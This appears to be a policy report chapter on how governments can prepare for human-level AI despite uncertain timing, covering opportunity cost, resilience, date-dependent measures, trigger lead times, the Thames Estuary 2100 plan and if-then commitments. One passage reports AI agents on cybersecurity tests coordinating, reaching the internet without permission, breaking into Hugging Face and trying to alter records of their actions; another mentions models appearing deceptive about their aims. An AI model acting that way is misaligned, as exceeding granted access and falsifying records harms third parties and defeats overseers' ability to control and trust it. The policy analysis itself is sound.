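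A policy's *opportunity cost* is the value of whatever else the government could have done with the same money and staff. A benefits department may have only 40 engineers who understand its computers. If it moves ten of them to AGI planning, it may take longer to fix errors that deprive people of money today. A budget that shows only the engineers' pay leaves out that harm.

Early rules can burden small firms more than large ones. Suppose a testing requirement costs every AI developer £2 million a year. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that earns £10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns £4 million. Some start-ups would close, leaving fewer companies in control of AI. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed rules could restrict open-source development or stop people from using AI for defence. A government can exempt small developers, but it would then need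 another way to deal with a small company that built a dangerous model.

Even a possible catastrophe does not justify unlimited spending. Suppose an AI disaster would cost £10 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening, so the expected loss is £100 billion. A £90 billion safety programme would cost less than that, but it might not be worth funding in full. If the first £1 billion removed half the risk and the other £89 billion removed only another tenth of the original risk, the first £1 billion would reduce the expected loss by £50 billion and the rest would reduce it by only £10 billion.

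So although early preparation is better than none, each increase in spending needs its own justification. In the worked example, moving from building capacity to a crash programme saves 20 if AGI arrives in 2028, but costs an extra 13 if it arrives in 2035 and 17 if it arrives in 2050.

The claim is most convincing for cheap measures that a government can reverse or repurpose. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policies should assume the earlier plausible dates, because being surprised by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building a testing laboratory too soon. The reasoning is weaker for a licensing law that drives small firms out of business, since repealing it would not bring them back. It also fails for anything that can't be ready in time, such as a major weapon system if AGI arrives in 2028.

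### Resilience instead of preparation for a sudden arrival

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether governments should prepare for a sudden arrival at all. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for treating AI like earlier technologies. In slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

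They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and to rely on *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear that nobody could control a superintelligent AI. They say such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose harms, such as inequality, would probably resemble those of earlier technologies (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For example, letting only a few approved companies build advanced AI might protect the public from an uncontrollable system, but those companies would gain wealth and power whether or not the danger was real.

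A government worried that AI will help criminals attack hospitals can restrict who may use the AI, or it can make hospitals more resilient by paying them to fix their software and keep offline copies of patient records. The second policy would help hospitals even if AI never improved again, because criminals already attack them.

Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of resilience measure:

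- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and policy skills that good defences require
- measures that help whatever course AI takes
- measures that make sense only if people remain in control of AI

The last item shows that not every resilience measure is robust. Offline records would help a hospital recover from an ordinary attack but might do little in the Take-Off scenario, in which an AI with hidden goals runs critical services.

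*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that people will be slow to adopt advanced AI and that AI progress has strict speed limits. It also rejects the idea that people could manage the risk by controlling AI without also making its goals match their own. If the forecasters are right, governments may not have decades to build up their defences.

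Officials can act without settling this dispute. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) reports that people on both sides largely agree about what to expect in the near term and which policies should come first. Both sides expect AI systems to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029, even if the systems do very well on tests. When people with such different long-term views support the same policy, that is a good sign that the policy is robust, though both sides could be wrong about the next few years.

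### Which measures depend on the date

Officials can sort their measures by asking whether each would be worthwhile if AGI arrived early, late or never. Sarma and colleagues say the measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track AI progress and international forums. These should also stay useful if researchers build AGI by methods very different from today's. The table rates some of these measures and others, and the ratings are judgements.

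| Measure | If AGI arrives early | If AGI arrives late or never | Depends on the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire staff who can test AI models | They can look for dangerous abilities before release | They can check the AI that hospitals and banks use | No |
| Decide who takes charge in each kind of AI emergency | Officials respond faster | The plan also helps with smaller incidents | No |
| Fix known security weaknesses in public services | Some attacks fail, though the most capable AI may find new ways in | Fewer criminals succeed | No |
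| Replace an old benefits computer system | It may not be ready in time | It helps in any recession | Partly |
| Build a power line only for expected AI demand | It may be too late | It may stand partly unused | Yes, it suits a middle date |
| Impose strict safety rules on all advanced AI now | They may prevent serious harm | They may drive out small firms for little benefit | Yes, it suits an early date |
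| Wait for job losses before expanding retraining | The first people to lose their jobs get little help | The government avoids training people for the wrong jobs | Yes, it suits a late date |

Sarma and colleagues would also fund AI research and train specialists continuously, regardless of the forecasts. These programmes take years to produce results, and repeatedly stopping and restarting them is expensive. They propose this partly to keep the United States ahead of its competitors, so a country without large AI companies might prefer to spend the money on using AI well.

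A measure's size can change its place in the table. Fifty testers would be useful at any date, but 5,000 would probably make sense only if AGI were close. When an expensive measure makes sense only for some arrival dates, officials can often separate out a cheap part that is useful at any date. For example, drafting an emergency income law and testing the payment system would cost little and would help in any severe recession. Paying everyone would make sense only if large numbers of people had lost their jobs.

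When a measure does depend on the arrival date, Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to state their assumption. A minister who postpones new retraining places could write, "This assumes that office redundancies will not rise sharply before 2032." A successor who reads that in 2029, with redundancies already rising, will know to review the decision.

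## Setting triggers early enough to act on

A minister who postpones a measure and records the assumption behind the delay still needs to know when to revisit the decision. Officials have to set each trigger by counting back from when the measure must work, so that the warning leaves enough lead time to put the measure in place.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to write plans that change over time. Planners commit to some actions now and set up a framework for choosing later ones. They find the point at which each action stops being enough, such as the sea level at which a wall is too low, and estimate when that point would come in different futures. Then they map which actions could follow, because some early choices rule out later ones.

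A government would begin with measures that are useful whenever human-level AI arrives, such as hiring testers. It would then choose indicators, set the levels at which they trigger a review of each plan, and prepare the next step. As a hypothetical example, suppose a testing institute can examine 20 models a year. Developers send it 10 this year, and the number grows by five a year, so the institute will reach capacity in two years. If hiring and training more testers takes a year, hiring has to start when the number reaches 15. The trigger therefore belongs at 15 models a year, and the money and job descriptions need to be ready by then.

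### How London plans for a rising sea

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, applies this method to flooding. It assumes that the sea will rise 90 centimetres by 2100 but can adapt to as much as 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The largest decision is what to do about the Thames Barrier, a set of gates that close when a very high tide threatens London. The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets out four options: improve the barrier, add places to store floodwater, build a new barrier, or build one with locks so that boats can pass when it is shut.

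The Environment Agency, which runs the plan, fixes how high the defences must eventually be and changes only the dates. It checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows and the condition of the walls, and updates the whole plan every ten years. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full revision.

| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
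|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

One of the plan's limits is an average of 50 barrier closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. The barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14, but one such year does not breach the limit. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports that only eight years since 1982 had more than five closures, with no statistically significant increase in the number. Officials who watched only closures would have seen no reason to act sooner. The agency still brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years, after adopting a higher projection of sea-level rise.

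The agency also found that it had underestimated how long it would take to plan the downstream work. It now allows 10 to 15 years, up from five, so planning for the 2040 deadline has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, not counting construction time. Because the agency had kept all four barrier options open, it could reconsider them when a review found their costs and benefits much closer than before.

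AI planners can copy the method but not the timetable, because AI capabilities may change much faster than sea level. The sea at the mouth of the Thames rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they will grow about 380-fold between two five-year reviews. AI developers also have a commercial interest in the results of capability measurements, a problem that doesn't arise with tide gauges.

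### Counting back from a working month

Suppose a law takes 18 months to draft, pass and staff, and must be in force when AI systems reach a 50 percent time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. The horizon keeps growing while parliament works, so the trigger has to be lower than the target:

trigger = target ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles about 2.6 times in 18 months, which is 5.9-fold growth. The trigger should therefore be set at 167 ÷ 5.9, or about 28 hours. The table repeats the calculation for faster growth and for two other lead times.

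| Doubling time | Trigger if the law takes 18 months | Trigger if officials need 3 more months to notice and agree | Trigger if the law already exists and takes 3 months to activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 hours | 21 hours | 124 hours |
| 4 months | 7 hours | 4 hours | 99 hours |
| 89 days | 2 hours | 1 hour | 82 hours |

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so AI systems have already passed the triggers at two and seven hours. A government that expects either of the faster doubling rates is too late to start a law that takes 18 months. Even if horizons double only every seven months, a 12-hour horizon in early February would reach the 28-hour trigger in late October 2026. Starting from METR's lower estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes, it would get there in late March 2027. Nobody could confirm that a system had reached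 28 hours with METR's present tasks, which become unreliable above 16 hours.

A legislature can avoid this problem by enacting some powers in advance and leaving them dormant. For example, it could pass a law that lets inspectors enter data centres only after a public tester has measured a horizon of 80 hours. The government would then need only a few months of lead time to activate the law.

Shortening the lead time also makes the trigger depend less on the forecast. With a lead time of 18 months, as for a law, the trigger for the slowest growth rate is 12 times as high as the one for the fastest. With a lead time of three months, it is only 1.5 times as high, so ministers who disagree about the pace of AI could agree on roughly the same trigger.

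Another reason to legislate early is that AI progress could speed up while parliament debates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses estimates of how much research effort it takes to improve AI software to calculate what would happen if AI did all the research. Progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months if those estimates kept holding and no other bottleneck appeared. Both conditions are doubtful; for example, a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the process. But if they held, a law begun on the day AI took over all AI research would come into force when a year's progress at today's pace took about five weeks.

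A government could activate a dormant power for the wrong reasons, or find that its wording no longer fits the technology. To limit these risks, the legislature could make each power expire after three years unless renewed, and require a vote within 30 days of activation. The government also needs to have trained inspectors on staff before it activates an inspection power, because it can't use the power without them.

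### Which signal for which policy

A time horizon is a suitable trigger for a law on testing or security, but it would be a poor one for unemployment benefits. Sarma and colleagues match each kind of policy to its own signal.

Security policy should respond to what a model has been shown to do, even before it goes on sale. Officials also need to ask whether the ability would help an attacker in practice. A design for a dangerous pathogen, for example, is of little use to someone who cannot get the materials or do the laboratory work.

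Job losses, falling wages and changes in productivity can trigger support for workers, provided the payment system already exists. However, Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, comparable new jobs might not appear in time for retraining to help.

Research funding should depend on neither signal.

One event can matter to several departments. A model that completes a month of programming work without human help is a security concern and also a warning to the employment ministry, which might review its plans without yet changing any benefits.

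### How quickly an indicator table goes out of date

Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, also list five areas to track. Each bears on a question that divides forecasters.

| Area and what to watch | Question it bears on | Status in early 2026 | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence: scores on tests that memorising cannot solve | Can present methods produce real reasoning? | Well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Out of date: about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier |
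| Research automation: share of AI research that AI does | Could AI speed up its own development? | AI helps with programming; people direct research strategy and form new hypotheses | Partly out of date: AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision |
| Economic utility: productivity and depth of adoption | How long after a capability appears does the economy change? | Some workers gain; national statistics show no clear effect | No clear change: coding rose far more than software releases |
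| Compute investment: cost of training runs, and whether more compute still helps | Do larger models bring diminishing returns? | The largest runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Unclear: total investment is a poor guide to the cost of one run |
| Sensitive capabilities: results of national security tests | Can AI carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them? | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to act alone on complex tasks | Out of date for cyberattacks |

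The entry on ARC-AGI-2 was doubtful from the start, because Sarma and colleagues report the 85 percent score elsewhere in the same publication. The research entry became outdated within months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI was writing over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code by May, and that some staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI.

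The last entry failed more dramatically. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Instead, agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. This was a complex operation that nobody had asked for, though it provides little evidence about whether AI could make a biological weapon.

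Three of the five entries were therefore out of date within about half a year. A government using such a table should date every entry, name the official who updates it, and replace phrases like "well below experts" with scores that someone can check.

### Should a trigger be automatic?

*If-then commitments* fix the response in advance. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines them as commitments to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those protections are missing.

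Its main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance more than 10 percent, the developer must ensure that users can't extract the advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

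People who expect this capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can accept the same commitment, because it requires little until the capability is near. The commitment also binds a company before the company has a finished product to sell. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) recommends that governments adopt similar policies, which would "automatically trigger" when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes triggers for public bodies that use AI. These would automatically tighten access, bring in independent reviewers or suspend a system, but Xavier has not tested the proposal.

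Sarma and colleagues also want triggers, but only to prompt officials to reassess their plans. For example, if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, officials should revisit any plan that assumes human-level AI will arrive late. Sarma and colleagues oppose fixing the response in advance because past milestones changed little policy, people dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully predict.

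*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws the opposite lesson from similar evidence. It considers a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause AI development if a model seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should pause now, as that commitment would have required.

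Neither argument shows that binding triggers fail. No law required anyone to act when AI passed a professional examination, so the lack of action shows only that a milestone changes little when no one has a duty to respond to it. The point about disputed thresholds is stronger. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments with climate change games in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When players did not know exactly where the danger began, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Countries that disagree about when AI becomes dangerous could have the same difficulty.

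Voluntary commitments also tend to weaken under the competitive pressure they are meant to resist. Carnegie Endowment suggests that early commitments include an exception for when a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. These exceptions are understandable, since a careful company that falls behind may have little influence on what others build. But they let companies weaken their commitments when competition is fiercest, which is why Carnegie Endowment expects regulation to be necessary in the long run.

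A government can make the less disruptive steps automatic and leave the more disruptive ones to ministers. When an AI system reaches the trigger level, a review starts, developers must give testers access, and the prepared bill goes to parliament. For a more disruptive step, such as blocking a release, the law could set a default that takes effect after 14 days unless the minister publishes reasons for refusing. This would let ministers respond to circumstances without letting them avoid a decision by doing nothing.

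### False alarms, missed alarms and gaming

Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If testers examine 20 models a year and one is dangerous, they will get an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false ones, so about half of all alarms will be false. If the government acts only when a second, equally accurate test with independent errors also flags the model, false alarms fall to about one every 20 years, but the chance of missing the dangerous model rises from 10 to 19 percent. The government should therefore start a review after one alarm but stop a release only if both tests flag the model.

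Some alarms are false because a model has memorised the answers to a test. Tests also miss some capabilities because the testers did not try different instructions or extra tools that might have helped the model do much better. The Carnegie Endowment recommends a buffer, meaning that protections start when tests suggest the capability is near. A wider buffer gives more time but produces more false alarms.

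If a duty begins when a model goes on sale, a developer can also avoid it by keeping its best model for internal research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds that existing reporting laws either inadequately cover such internal use or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Public testers should therefore measure the trigger themselves, including in models that are not for sale.

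*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk. A company could keep a model's capability score just below the threshold while making the model cheaper and more widely available, which might increase the danger. Officials should track incidents and usage as well as capabilities.

### Who declares that AI has crossed the line

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) recommends letting the AI safety institutes of several countries decide when AI is too close to escaping human control. One reader objected that this leaves the crucial details for the institutes to work out later. The objection is fair, because testers can measure whether a model has passed a threshold, but someone with political authority has to set that threshold first.

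Ministers should not control the declaration that a trigger has been reached either, because they may prefer not to act and could keep the result secret, as the US administration has done with its testing centre's assessments. It would be safer for parliament to set the trigger level, the testing institute to declare and publish the result, and a named minister to decide on the response. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* proposes making developers prove that their plans keep risks acceptable, which would help when a test is inconclusive.

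The levels in this example are illustrative.

| Policy | Trigger | Automatic step | Decision left to ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI developers | Public testers measure an 80-hour time horizon | Developers must give inspectors access | Whether to block a release |
| Support for laid-off office workers | Claims rise 30 percent over two quarters | The benefits department hires extra staff | Whether to extend payments |
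| AI research funding | None | The programme continues | How much to spend |

Companies and other agencies also need to know what they are expected to do. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their own if-then plans. Each organization would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. An official could then discover, for instance, that a power company's plan relied on a cloud provider that had made no commitments. Developers might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own trigger.

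### Triggers already in law

The EU's AI Act contains a numerical trigger, but it measures computing power. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold itself. California's SB-53 covers models trained above a threshold ten times as high.

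A compute trigger is hard to dispute, and a developer can tell before training ends that a model will set it off. But Xavier points out that recent gains in capability have also come from further training after the main run and from letting models work longer on each answer, so rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. A highly capable model could use too little training compute to set off the trigger.

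No government appears to have enacted a trigger based on a measured time horizon or on cognitive breadth. Section 1535 calls for forecasts and measurable goals from the Pentagon, but sets no level at which anyone must act. A government building on the EU's approach could select models for testing based on the computing power used to train them, then use the test results to decide which dormant powers take effect.
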